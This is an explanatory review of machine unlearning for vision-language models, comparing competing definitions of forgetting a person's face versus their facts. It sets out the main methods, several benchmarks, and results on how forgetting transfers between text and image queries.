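# Why unlearning for vision-language models has no common problem definition

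## What is machine unlearning, and what changes when a model also reads images?

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and California has a similar rule. But deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it, as Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Identity Lives*. Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much. Research on unlearning began with classifiers and moved on to language models. Since 2024 it has also covered vision-language models, which are language models that take both images and text as input. Many papers call them multimodal large language models, or MLLMs.

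Suppose a woman who is not a public figure finds that such a model can name her from a photograph and state where she lives, and she asks the company behind it to make the model no longer know her. The company could take her request to be about her face, and stop the model from naming her when it is shown her photo. It could take the request to be about facts, so that typing her name no longer brings up her home town, or it could decide she means both. It could also try to undo the effect of the particular articles and photographs she appears in, whatever answers the model then gives. Or it could train the model to decline every question about her.

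Researchers have adopted each of these readings. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) lists two competing definitions in the recent literature. Under one, unlearning removes visual knowledge of a person or thing but keeps the textual knowledge. Under the other, it removes both. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, where they argue that a person's name, face, location, personal records and relatives are all access paths to one identity. On this view, a model that can no longer give the woman's address but can still match her face to one of her documents has lost a fact about her but retained her identity.

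Text-only requests are hardly clearer. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the example "Forget Stephen King", which could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. Requests are even less clear when the person is famous. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) doubted that forgetting a former US president is even meaningful, and used a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article as their model case.

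### The classical definition

The classical definition avoids these ambiguities because it concerns data and not people. In the version that Yoon and colleagues set out, $D$ is the training set, the forget set $F$ is a precisely specified part of it, and the retain set is what remains, $R = D \setminus F$. Write $\Theta_R$ for a model trained on $R$ alone. This is the reference model. An unlearning procedure starts from the model trained on all of $D$ and produces an updated model $\Theta'$. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if

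$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance $\tau$. One popular way to measure closeness comes from differential privacy. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both small, someone inspecting the result could hardly tell whether it came from unlearning or from honest retraining. Yoon and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for this dataset-defined deletion alone.

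The definition allows an unlearned model to give some correct answers, because the reference model will sometimes guess right. Sun and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, about five invented people before teaching it anything about them, and between 8 and 15 per cent of its answers contained the correct one. A model that has forgotten those people should score in about the same range. A score of zero would suggest that the model is refusing to answer or is broken.

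Extending this to images takes almost no new mathematics. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) makes each item of $D$ a pair, an image with its text, and measures closeness over the model's outputs on both kinds of input together. The hard part is choosing $F$. The woman's face may appear, unnamed, in the background of a stranger's holiday picture, and her name may appear in articles that have no picture. The definition doesn't determine whether the stranger's photo belongs in the forget set, because it takes $F$ as given.

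Often nobody can list $F$. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume they have no access to any of the original training data, including the part to forget, and they write a substitute forget set from public facts about their targets. This is a sensible way to work with a finished model, but $F$ is then no longer a subset of $D$, and no one can train the reference model to check the result.

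### How a model gets from a photograph to a fact

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, describe the most common design, that of the LLaVA family of open models. It has three parts. A vision encoder $g$ turns the picture into a list of vectors. A projector $W$ converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model $f$ then receives the converted picture followed by the question, and processes them as one sequence:

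$$\text{answer} = f([\,W g(\text{image}),\ \text{question}\,]).$$

Developers build models of this kind by connecting image parts to a language model that has already trained on text. Other models, called native models, train on images and text together from the start.

When a vision-language model is shown a photo of someone and asked, "Where was this person born?", the answer isn't in the picture. The model has to recognise the face and then recall the stored fact about that person. Cohen and colleagues call these two steps identification and extraction. In their example, "Who is Robin Williams's spouse?" needs only extraction, while a photo of the actor with the question "Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?" needs both steps.

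A model can recognise the subject of a picture but fail to recall facts about it, even when no one has tried to separate the two steps. Cohen and colleagues kept only the people, landmarks, paintings and logos that a model could already name from a picture, then asked it the same questions about them using either the name or the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45 per cent correctly with the name and 28 per cent with the picture. For Qwen2-VL the gap was much smaller, at 48 and 43 per cent. When asked for a spouse or a parent, the models commonly replied with the subject's own name, so they seem to have completed the first step but not the second. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, report that models lose about half their ability to recall facts when a picture replaces the name.

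*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why many vision-language models recall facts less well from pictures than from text. In a text-only model, the facts associated with a name are retrieved in the early layers by the MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process one position of the sequence at a time. In LLaVA-type models, a picture only becomes a recognisable person or place in the middle layers, too late for this retrieval. To test this, the researchers took questions that the text model got right and the vision-language model got wrong, and copied the early MLP outputs from the first into the second. On average, that recovered 35 per cent of the lost accuracy, against 16 per cent when they copied into random positions. So late recognition explains some of the loss, but probably not all of it. Of the 14 models they compared with a text-only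 counterpart or text-only input, 11 recalled facts less well from pictures. Two Gemma 3 models showed no loss and the largest Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better with pictures, so the weakness isn't inherent in reading images.

Ko and colleagues investigated where LLaVA-1.5-7B stores facts about people. They gave the model a face and the question "Where does this person live?", then swapped in someone else's face so that the model lost the answer. Next they restored the model's original internal activity one component at a time to see which component brought the answer back. They did the same with names. The answer came back when they restored MLPs in layers 0 to 5 for names and layers 7 to 12 for faces. Information may pass through a component without being stored there, so they also copied weights from a model that had learned these people into one that had not. Copying the MLP weights alone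 restored about 80 per cent of what copying the MLP and attention weights together did, and copying the attention weights alone restored 58 per cent. The people were invented, and the researchers had taught the model about them by fine-tuning, so facts from the original training may be stored elsewhere.

In the woman's case, breaking either step stops the model from answering correctly. If the model stops recognising her face, it fails the question under her photo, but anyone who types her name still gets her birthplace. If it loses the birthplace, it fails the question whether given her photo or her name, but it can still name her from a snapshot taken in the street. The model may also retain both abilities but fail to connect them, as happened with LLaVA-1.5-7B on many facts before anyone had attempted unlearning. Someone who asks one question about a picture and gets a wrong answer can't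 tell which of these has happened.

Other questions, such as "What colour is this person's hair?", need no stored fact, and an unlearned model should still answer them. Ko and colleagues estimated how much the two kinds of question depend on the same weights, and found the most overlap in the vision encoder and projector and the least in the language model's MLPs. Editing the vision encoder or projector to remove recognition is therefore more likely to damage the model's general ability to describe pictures than editing the MLPs.

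### One objective, several methods

Almost every method in this field minimises a sum of two terms. Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, write it for data made of an image $I$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,Q,A)\sim F}\big[\ell_f(A \mid I,Q;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(I,Q,A)\sim R}\big[\ell_r(A \mid I,Q;\theta)\big].$$

The forgetting loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer gives the target answers. The retention loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still behaves properly on everything else, which researchers call its utility. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between forgetting and utility.

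Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of $\ell_f$. It reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make the right answer less likely, and has no retention term. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed why this tends to ruin the model: the loss has no lower bound, and the updates can stay just as strong after the answer has become improbable, until the model outputs gibberish. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, tested both methods under the same protocol on a model whose utility score before unlearning was 0.42 out of 1. The score fell to 0.07 with gradient ascent and 0.40 with gradient difference. A method closely related to gradient difference keeps the model's output probabilities on retained data near those of the original model, instead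 of training on the retained answers.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, weakens the gradient-ascent update as the target answer becomes less likely. If $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, the NPO loss is the average of $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$ over the forget set. For each example, the gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks towards zero as $r$ falls. With $\beta = 1$, it is about 0.02 once the answer has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

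To train a model on refusals, researchers replace each answer in the forget set with something like "I do not know" and train normally on the result together with the retain set, without reversing the gradient. The model learns to abstain, but as Chen and colleagues note, abstention does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal representations instead of training directly on its answers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the representations of forget data towards random vectors while keeping those of retain data close to the original model's. This turns the model's representation of the target material into noise partway through the computation.

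The last family changes only selected parts of the network. MMUnlearner estimates which weights matter much more for what the model should forget than for what it should keep, and applies gradient ascent only to those weights. MANU, a pruning method, ranks neurons by their importance to the forget set relative to the retain set and sets the contribution of the top-ranked ones to zero.

MMUnlearner also shows that two projects can use the shared formula and still require opposite results for the same text. It aims to remove visual recognition, so it places text about the target person in the set to preserve. Under the definition that removes both visual and textual knowledge, the same text would go in the forget set.

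The forgetting loss can be chosen in just as many ways. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying what replaces it, refusal training supplies a specific replacement, and RMU pushes the model's activations toward noise. Guang and colleagues define the ideal as a model that never saw the forget set, and they reward natural-sounding refusals because they expect such a model to say it lacks the information. That is doubtful as a general rule, because the untaught Qwen3-VL models answered some of Sun and colleagues' questions correctly, so they did not always decline.

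Papers on vision-language models share an objective but differ on what goes into $F$, what goes into $R$, and what counts as having forgotten. Chen and colleagues sort the existing benchmarks by purpose into privacy, safety and copyright. Sorting the tasks by what the model must lose gives finer categories.

| Task | What it removes | A question that should stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a face | The step from a person's picture to the name | "Who is this?" |
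| Forgetting a person's private facts | Stored facts about the person, in some versions along with the face | "Where does Jane Doe live?" |
| Forgetting a fact in text and pictures alike | One fact, whichever access path a query takes | "Where was Taylor Swift born?", typed or asked under her photo |
| Forgetting an answer about one picture | The answer to a particular pairing of image and question | "Who designed the building in this photo?" |
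| Forgetting one person among several | That person's identity and facts, and nobody else's | "Who is standing on the left?" |
| Removing harmful knowledge | Dangerous content that an image and a question draw out together | "How do I make what this picture shows?" |
| Removing copyrighted material | Protected characters and logos, with the background knowledge about them | "Which film is this character from?" |
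| Removing false content | Misinformation attached to a person or an event | "What scandal was this player involved in?" |

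## Does forgetting a person mean losing the face, the facts or both?

Researchers disagree about what forgetting a person means. Some define it as removing both visual recognition of the person and textual facts about them, while others define it as removing only visual recognition.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, write that "there remains ambiguity in defining MLLM unlearning" and favor the narrow definition. In a May 2026 paper, *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, five members of that team call unlearning "typically defined as forgetting target visual knowledge", but they cite only two papers for this, one of them their own. They also test their method on MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR, which other researchers built for the broad definition.

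### Losing both

The case for removing both the face and the facts starts from the right to erasure. In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) take that right to cover every trace of a person in text and pictures. They warn that removing one kind of information may leave the other, such as a face that the model still links to a name.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, start from a similar case, a developer who must remove someone's confidential information at both levels. Their benchmark covers 500 invented people, each with a computer-generated portrait and a profile written by the language model GPT-4o, and 153 real celebrities. Half of its 20,754 questions include a picture and half are text-only. No one can be sure what an existing model has learned about a private person, so the researchers first fine-tune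 the model on the invented profiles, giving it what is called planted knowledge, and then try to remove some of it.

The forget set is everything about 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the invented people. The model must keep what it learned about the others, what it already knew about the celebrities, and its general reasoning and helpfulness. Liu and colleagues score it on three kinds of question:

- multiple choice, by accuracy;
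- free answers, by their word overlap with the correct answer (a measure called ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1) and by a grade from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o gives for factual accuracy;
- fill-in-the-blank sentences that supply only the person's name, by exact match.

They also test the forgotten people with new poses and reworded questions, to catch methods that block only the exact examples used in unlearning.

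None of the methods Liu and colleagues tried removed people cleanly. When LLaVA-1.5-7B had to forget 5 per cent of the people, gradient ascent lowered its multiple-choice accuracy on them from 51.7 to 44.4 per cent and its fill-in accuracy from 25.8 to 17.2 per cent. Its grade for factual accuracy fell from 6.78 to 3.38 on the people to forget, but also from 6.41 to 2.97 on the people to keep. Instructing the model not to reveal private information did far less damage but also caused far less forgetting, as fill-in accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues count a lower score on the forgotten people as better all the way down to zero, and they report no reference model to set a more realistic target.

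CLEAR, by Dontsov and colleagues, gives a synthetic face to each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a text-only unlearning benchmark. It adds 3,770 generated pictures, with captions, to TOFU's 4,000 text questions. The model must lose the biographies and faces of 2, 10 or 20 authors. It must keep those of the remaining authors, the faces of 150 real celebrities and its ability to answer everyday picture questions. The main score combines three measures: word overlap, the probability the model gives to the right answer among several options, and its preference for a reworded true answer over false ones.

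The reference model scored 0.19 on the forget set and 0.51 on the retain set. Before unlearning, the full model scored 0.35 and 0.51. Gradient ascent and RMU reduced both scores to zero. DPO and LLMU best balanced forgetting and retention. DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answer, scored 0.22 and 0.48. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on such refusals, scored 0.25 and 0.51. These figures need some caution because the paper elsewhere reports forget scores of 0.28 and 0.33 for the same two methods, also applied to text and pictures together.

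Dontsov and colleagues also score how closely each unlearned model resembles the reference model by comparing the two models' distributions of one of those measures, with 1 being a perfect match. This score comes closest to the classical definition of unlearning, but it hardly separates success from failure, because the model that had forgotten nothing scored 0.85 and no method did better.

FIUBench falls between the two definitions. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that making a model unable to describe a face would protect nobody, since whoever uploads the photo has already seen it. They say it would also damage the model's general ability to interpret images. They want the model to forget the private information linked to the face, such as a name, an address or a medical record. They exclude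 text-only questions because they consider these part of unlearning for language models.

Ma and colleagues' dataset pairs 400 synthetic faces with random names, addresses, phone numbers, incomes, health records and criminal histories, and includes 20 picture questions about each face. By default, the model must forget 5 per cent of the faces. It must still describe visible features, answer questions about the other faces and do well on general benchmarks. They score forgetting by counting how many key words of the correct answer appear in the model's replies to the original question and to paraphrases of it. They also compare the model statistically with a reference model and run a membership inference attack, which uses the probabilities of the least expected words in an answer to judge whether that answer was in the training data.

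The attack exposed a weakness in refusal training. On a 3-billion-parameter LLaVA model, refusal training cut the key-word score to 6.9, below the reference model's 13.3, so by that measure the model had forgotten enough. But its attack score was 64.2, against 12.3 for the reference model. Refusal training had suppressed the private facts in the model's answers without removing them. Gradient ascent came close to the reference model on both measures, with a key-word score of 14.0 and an attack score of 13.0, but it left average utility at 42.5, less than half the reference model's 88.6.

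All of FIUBench's questions come with a picture, so a model that had lost only its recognition of the chosen faces could pass.

### Losing the face alone

In 2024, Single Image Unlearning targeted visual recognition alone. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, proposed this as the general definition of unlearning for vision-language models. They argue that the language model already holds the textual facts, and that training on pictures links those facts to what people and things look like. Unlearning should undo these links, so that the model behaves as if it had not been trained on the person's pictures during that stage. They require that the model fail to recognise the person in a picture, but still recognise everything else in the picture and answer text-only questions about the person.

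Gradient ascent on picture questions is the obvious way to remove recognition of a face, but it may also damage what the model knows about the person. It makes the correct answer to a question like "What does this person do?" less likely, and that answer is a textual fact. MMUnlearner tries to avoid this damage by choosing which weights to change.

The method needs two sets of questions. The target set $T$ contains picture questions about the people to forget. The preserved set $P$ contains text-only questions about those same people, together with picture questions and text-only questions about everyone else. For each weight $\theta_i$ of the original model, the researchers calculate how strongly the loss on each set responds to a small change in that weight, and square the result. They then take the ratio

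$$\rho_i = \frac{(\partial L_T/\partial\theta_i)^2}{(\partial L_P/\partial\theta_i)^2}.$$

The squared gradients approximate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how much a model's output depends on each weight. If the ratio $\rho_i$ is at least 1, the mask value $m_i$ is 1 and forgetting can change the weight. Otherwise, $m_i$ is 0 and the weight stays fixed. For example, a weight with squared gradients of 0.04 on $T$ and 0.01 on $P$ has a ratio of 4, so it can change. If the values were swapped, the ratio would be 0.25 and the weight would stay fixed.

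Training then combines two updates at each step, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla L_f\big) - \eta\,\nabla L_r.$$

The first update is gradient ascent on picture questions about the people to forget, and the mask confines it to the open weights. The second is ordinary training on picture questions about the people to keep, and it can change any weight. The method uses text-only questions to help choose the open weights but doesn't train on them. The protection they give is also relative, because a weight that matters a great deal for textual facts is still open if it matters slightly more for the target pictures.

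Wang and colleagues, and later the null-space team, pursued the same goal by freezing the language model and training only the vision encoder and projector. This approach relies on the division between identification and extraction. If the visual parts recognise the person, changing them should be enough to remove the face, and the frozen language model should keep its facts. The first method, visual knowledge distillation, adds a loss that keeps the projector's output for retained pictures close to that of the original model. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent.

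| Method | Forgotten people, with photo | Forgotten people, text only | Retained people, with photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 |
| Gradient ascent on picture questions | 43.2 | 32.5 | 45.0 |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 |
| Visual knowledge distillation | 29.8 | 35.8 | 45.0 |
| Null-space method | 29.6 | 38.4 | 45.0 |

Although gradient ascent used only picture questions, it lowered the model's text-only accuracy more than its accuracy with photos. MMUnlearner did the opposite, lowering accuracy by 14.6 points with photos and 4.2 points on text alone. On CLEAR, MMUnlearner lowered accuracy on forgotten faces from 63.3 to 36.2 per cent but the text score only from 0.367 to 0.348, whereas gradient ascent lowered the text score to 0.153. With Qwen2-VL-7B on MLLMU-Bench, MMUnlearner lowered accuracy with photos from 55.2 to 44.0 per cent and left text-only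 accuracy almost unchanged.

Liu and colleagues designed MLLMU-Bench so that a lower score in the middle column is better, but Huo and colleagues use the same benchmark and treat a higher score as better. Gradient ascent's 32.5, the lowest score in that column, is therefore the best result by Liu's standard and the worst by Huo's.

In one of their examples, Anika Graves is an invented architect born in 1985. After gradient ascent or NPO, the model still identified the woman in her portrait as an architect, but gave her birth year as 1992 when asked about her by name. After MMUnlearner, it called the woman in the portrait a marine biologist but gave the right birth year. Under the narrow definition, this is a success, even though the model now confidently states the wrong occupation.

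MMUnlearner seems to suppress some face recognition rather than erase it. When Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had been through MMUnlearner for five epochs on a fifth of the forgotten image data, its accuracy on forgotten faces rose from 29.1 to 37.4 per cent, about halfway back to its original level. With their own method, accuracy rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 per cent.

A frozen language model should answer text-only questions exactly as before. With the null-space method, the text-only score stays at 38.4 per cent, as expected. With visual knowledge distillation, it fell to 35.8 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the method.

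Wang and colleagues prefer the narrow definition because they think it is more flexible. It separates visual from textual knowledge, so a developer can remove either one. To remove both, a developer can first use a method for vision-language models to remove the face, then a method for language models to remove the facts. If this works, the broad definition combines two tasks that developers could do separately, and the narrow one is the better one to build on. Their main experiments cover only the first step, and whether the second works when someone asks with a picture depends on how far forgetting carries over between text and images.

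### Losing some of the facts

Both definitions treat a person's facts as a single block that a model either keeps or forgets. Liu and colleagues listed the removal of a single attribute, such as residence, as future work. Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *PPU-Bench*, argue that people rarely ask for complete erasure and more often want particular sensitive facts removed. They give no figures on actual requests, but a doctor, for example, may want a model to forget her home address and retain the location of her practice.

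PPU-Bench uses 500 real public figures and pre-trained knowledge, so nobody has to plant anything. Guang and colleagues sorted facts from Wikipedia into basic, normal and sensitive, turned them into questions, and discarded those that Qwen3-VL-8B could not already answer reasonably well. That left 24,334 questions, half with a photo and half text-only. There are three settings:

- **Complete:** the model must forget everything about 5, 15 or 30 per cent of the people.
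- **Selective:** it must forget the sensitive facts about each person and keep the basic and normal ones.
- **Personalised:** it must forget the facts that this particular person would want removed. Three language models, each told to answer as the person, chose these facts by majority vote, and the researchers checked the reasons given.

Scoring again uses multiple-choice, free-answer and fill-in-the-blank questions about what the model should forget and what it should keep, plus a general test of picture understanding. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly before and after unlearning with gradient difference. The complete setting is the one in which the model should forget 30 per cent of the people.

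| Setting | To forget, with photo | To forget, text only | To keep, with photo | To keep, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.4 → 14.0 | 60.0 → 62.3 | 62.1 → 62.7 | 62.3 → 64.6 |
| Selective | 65.3 → 34.8 | 60.2 → 31.2 | 59.9 → 64.4 | 62.3 → 65.4 |
| Personalised | 62.5 → 58.9 | 57.5 → 52.7 | 61.2 → 64.8 | 63.1 → 65.5 |

In the complete setting, the model forgot the faces but none of the facts. Guang and colleagues found the same with MMUnlearner, and with gradient difference on a second model, Gemma3-12B. A developer who looked only at the picture questions would think the model had forgotten the people entirely.

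The selective setting produced a different kind of forgetting, plausibly because the model could not satisfy the training objective by no longer recognising the face. That works when every question about a face belongs to the forget set, but here the model still had to link the face to a birthplace and a profession, so training had to act on the facts themselves. Accuracy on the sensitive facts roughly halved, with and without a photo, but the score for general picture understanding also dropped from 90.1 to 84.2.

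In the personalised setting, gradient difference barely worked. The facts to forget no longer form a category, so the model can't learn a general rule such as "nothing about health or scandals" and must learn a separate boundary for each person. Results also depended heavily on the type of question. After MMUnlearner, the model largely stopped producing the facts to forget in free answers to picture questions, where word overlap fell from 0.625 to 0.197. But it could still pick those facts out of a list, and its multiple-choice accuracy on them rose from 62.5 to 67.9 per cent.

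To teach the boundary directly, Guang and colleagues compare facts about the same person. Let $\ell(f)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the answer to a question the model should forget, and $\ell(r)$ the same for one it should keep. A higher value means a less likely answer. They add the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (\ell(f) - \ell(r))\big),\qquad m = 1.5,$$

averaged over all such pairs for each person. It reaches zero once the unwanted answer is, per token, less likely than the wanted one by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Added to gradient difference, it brought accuracy on the personalised facts down to 23.5 per cent with a photo and 32.3 per cent without. Accuracy on the facts to keep stayed within about a point of its original level. So much of the failure in the personalised setting came from an objective that never contrasted one person's facts with each other.

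*Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) defines the task formally. A profile is an image $I_p$ with a set of attributes $\mathcal{A}_p$, each of which has a value. A request names some of these attributes to forget, $\mathcal{A}_p^F$, but never all of them. $S$ is the rate at which the model recovers answers. After unlearning, $S$ should be as low as possible on the named attributes, for both the original questions and rewordings. It may fall by no more than a small tolerance on the same person's remaining attributes, on other invented people, and on real people. The requirement to retain the same person's other attributes is new. MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR and FIUBench all draw their retain sets from other people, so they can't show whether a method that removes a person's address also removes everything else about them.

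Lin and colleagues rebuilt MLLMU-Bench's invented profiles for this purpose as AMU-Bench. They tested four existing methods on three models, with requests to forget facts about 5 per cent of the people, and found large differences between kinds of fact. Accuracy on fill-in questions about the attribute to be forgotten averaged 0.3 per cent for numbers such as birth dates and salaries, 15 per cent for short text such as a school or a medical condition, and 20 per cent for longer descriptions such as hobbies or family background. Numbers are probably easy to disrupt because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

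Keeping the target person's other facts was harder than keeping facts about other people. Lin and colleagues tested five unlearning methods, including their own, on three kinds of attribute with LLaVA-1.5-7B. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, fill-in accuracy was lower for the target person's remaining facts than for people who weren't targeted for removal.

Their own method, CLRP, does not change the model's weights. It looks for the layer whose activity contributes most to the unwanted answer, estimates which directions in that layer vary more with the unwanted attribute than with the facts to keep, and shrinks those directions whenever the model runs. For long descriptions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, fill-in accuracy on the unwanted attribute was 4 per cent, against 20 per cent for the best of the older methods. Yet the model still chose the right option in 44 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and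 its free answers had an overlap score of 0.42 with the truth, higher than after refusal training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a low fill-in score may reflect a blocked answer format rather than erasure. Because the weights stay the same, switching off the intervention restores the facts.

### One person under three definitions

Ilka Brandner is an invented pharmacist who lives in Graz and has epilepsy. A model has learned her face and these facts. The table shows which questions the model should still answer correctly after unlearning, assuming the third kind of request names only her epilepsy.

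| Question | Narrow: face only | Broad: face and facts | One fact: epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her photo: "Who is this?" | No | No | Yes |
| Her photo: "What is this person's job?" | No | No | Yes |
| Her photo: "What illness does this person have?" | No | No | No |
| "What is Ilka Brandner's job?" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "What illness does Ilka Brandner have?" | Yes | No | No |
| Her photo: "What colour is her hair?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

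Suppose the model no longer recognises her face but has lost nothing else. It fully passes the narrow test and would pass FIUBench, which has no text-only questions. It fails the broad test because it still answers questions that give her name. Gradient difference had this effect on Qwen3-VL-8B in the complete setting of PPU-Bench, where accuracy fell to 14.0 per cent with photos but stayed at 62.3 per cent without them. Such a model also fails both parts of the third test, because anyone who knows her name can still learn that she has epilepsy, and the model can't tell from her photo that she is a pharmacist.

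A model that has forgotten only that she has epilepsy passes the third test and fails the other two, because it can still name her from a snapshot. A model that has forgotten her face and every fact about her passes the broad test but loses marks on the narrow test for not knowing her job. Any two columns differ on at least one question, so no model can fully satisfy two of these definitions at once.

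The argument from flexibility looks weaker here than it did with two definitions. A developer who has removed Brandner's face can then remove the facts about her to get the broad result. But removing more can't produce the result in the third column, because there the model must still recognise her. To meet that request, the developer would have to leave her face in the model and remove only the fact of her epilepsy, for questions that use her photo as well as those that use her name.

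## Does forgetting carry over between text and pictures?

Forgetting carries over only partly, and more from pictures to text than the reverse. A model that unlearns a fact from pictures also gets worse at the same question in text, but one that unlearns it from text alone will usually still answer when given a photo. The clearest evidence comes from UNLINK-VL, a benchmark that Liu, Chen and colleagues released in August 2026 to measure this transfer.

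### One fact, asked by name and by picture

In UNLINK-VL, a fact is a triple of an entity, a relation and an answer, $k = (E, r, o)$, such as (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading). Each triple gives two questions with the same answer. In this example, one names Swift and has no picture, while the other shows her photo and asks where "the person in the image" was born. The training material also comes in both forms, so researchers can choose the forms for unlearning and testing independently. This gives four settings: text to text, text to picture, picture to picture, and picture to text.

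The 250 targets are real people, landmarks, films, albums, organisations and other things that a picture can identify. Liu, Chen and colleagues kept only targets that both the Qwen3-VL and the Llama-3.2-Vision families recognised by name and by picture, so a wrong answer after unlearning probably doesn't reflect earlier ignorance. Every target has two images, one for unlearning and one for testing. A model that has only learned to fail on a particular photo will therefore not pass. The questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and form four test sets:

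- the Forget Set, 11,906 direct questions about the targets;
- the Rewrite Set, the same questions in GPT-4o's rewording;
- the Multi-Hop Set, 3,398 questions that chain two facts, as in asking for the country that contains someone's birthplace;
- the Retain Set, 20,351 questions about 500 related entities that the model should still know.

The team tested unlearning on Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. They first had the models write short passages stating the facts about each target. Gradient ascent and NPO suppress these passages, while DPO trains the model to prefer versions with false facts. The fourth method is refusal training. The team ran each method twice, once updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

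The table gives accuracy on the Forget Set, in per cent, for Qwen3-VL-8B when all the weights could change.

| Method | Unlearned from text, asked in text | Unlearned from text, asked with a picture | Unlearned from pictures, asked with a picture | Unlearned from pictures, asked in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
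| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

Training with NPO on text passages lowered scores by 35.3 points on text questions and 11.6 on picture questions, about a third as much. Training on picture passages lowered scores by 37.4 points on picture questions and 22.2 on text questions, about three fifths as much. The other methods gave similar results, with 26 to 33 per cent of the effect carrying over from text to pictures and 59 to 63 per cent from pictures to text. For NPO with LoRA on Qwen3-VL-32B, 33 per cent carried over from text to pictures and 63 per cent from pictures to text.

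In one published example, a model had unlearned Taylor Swift's birthplace from text with NPO. When asked about her by name, it replied that it didn't know the exact location, but when shown her photo, it answered "West Reading".

Even after picture-based unlearning with NPO, the model answered 62.9 per cent of text questions correctly, so Liu, Chen and colleagues are generous to conclude that such unlearning "remains effective" on text. The transfer from text to pictures also looks weaker than the table suggests when the targets are compared with the Retain Set, the entities the model was supposed to keep. After NPO on text, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.9 points for the retained entities and 11.6 points for the targets. With gradient ascent, it fell by 17.0 points for the retained entities and 8.4 for the targets. The little forgetting that reached the picture questions may therefore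 just be general damage. LoRA did less damage, but the targets lost at most 2.6 points more than the retained entities.

When models unlearned from pictures, some of the transfer to text was specific to the targets. After NPO, text accuracy fell by 22.2 points for the targets and 12.5 for the retained entities. Gradient ascent again did badly, reducing accuracy almost equally for the two groups, by 18.3 and 17.3 points.

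Even when the modality stayed the same, forgetting depended on how the question was asked. After unlearning on pictures with NPO, the model correctly answered 45.2 per cent of the direct picture questions, but 53.8 per cent of the reworded ones. Its accuracy on picture questions that chain two facts fell only from 66.9 to 50.7 per cent.

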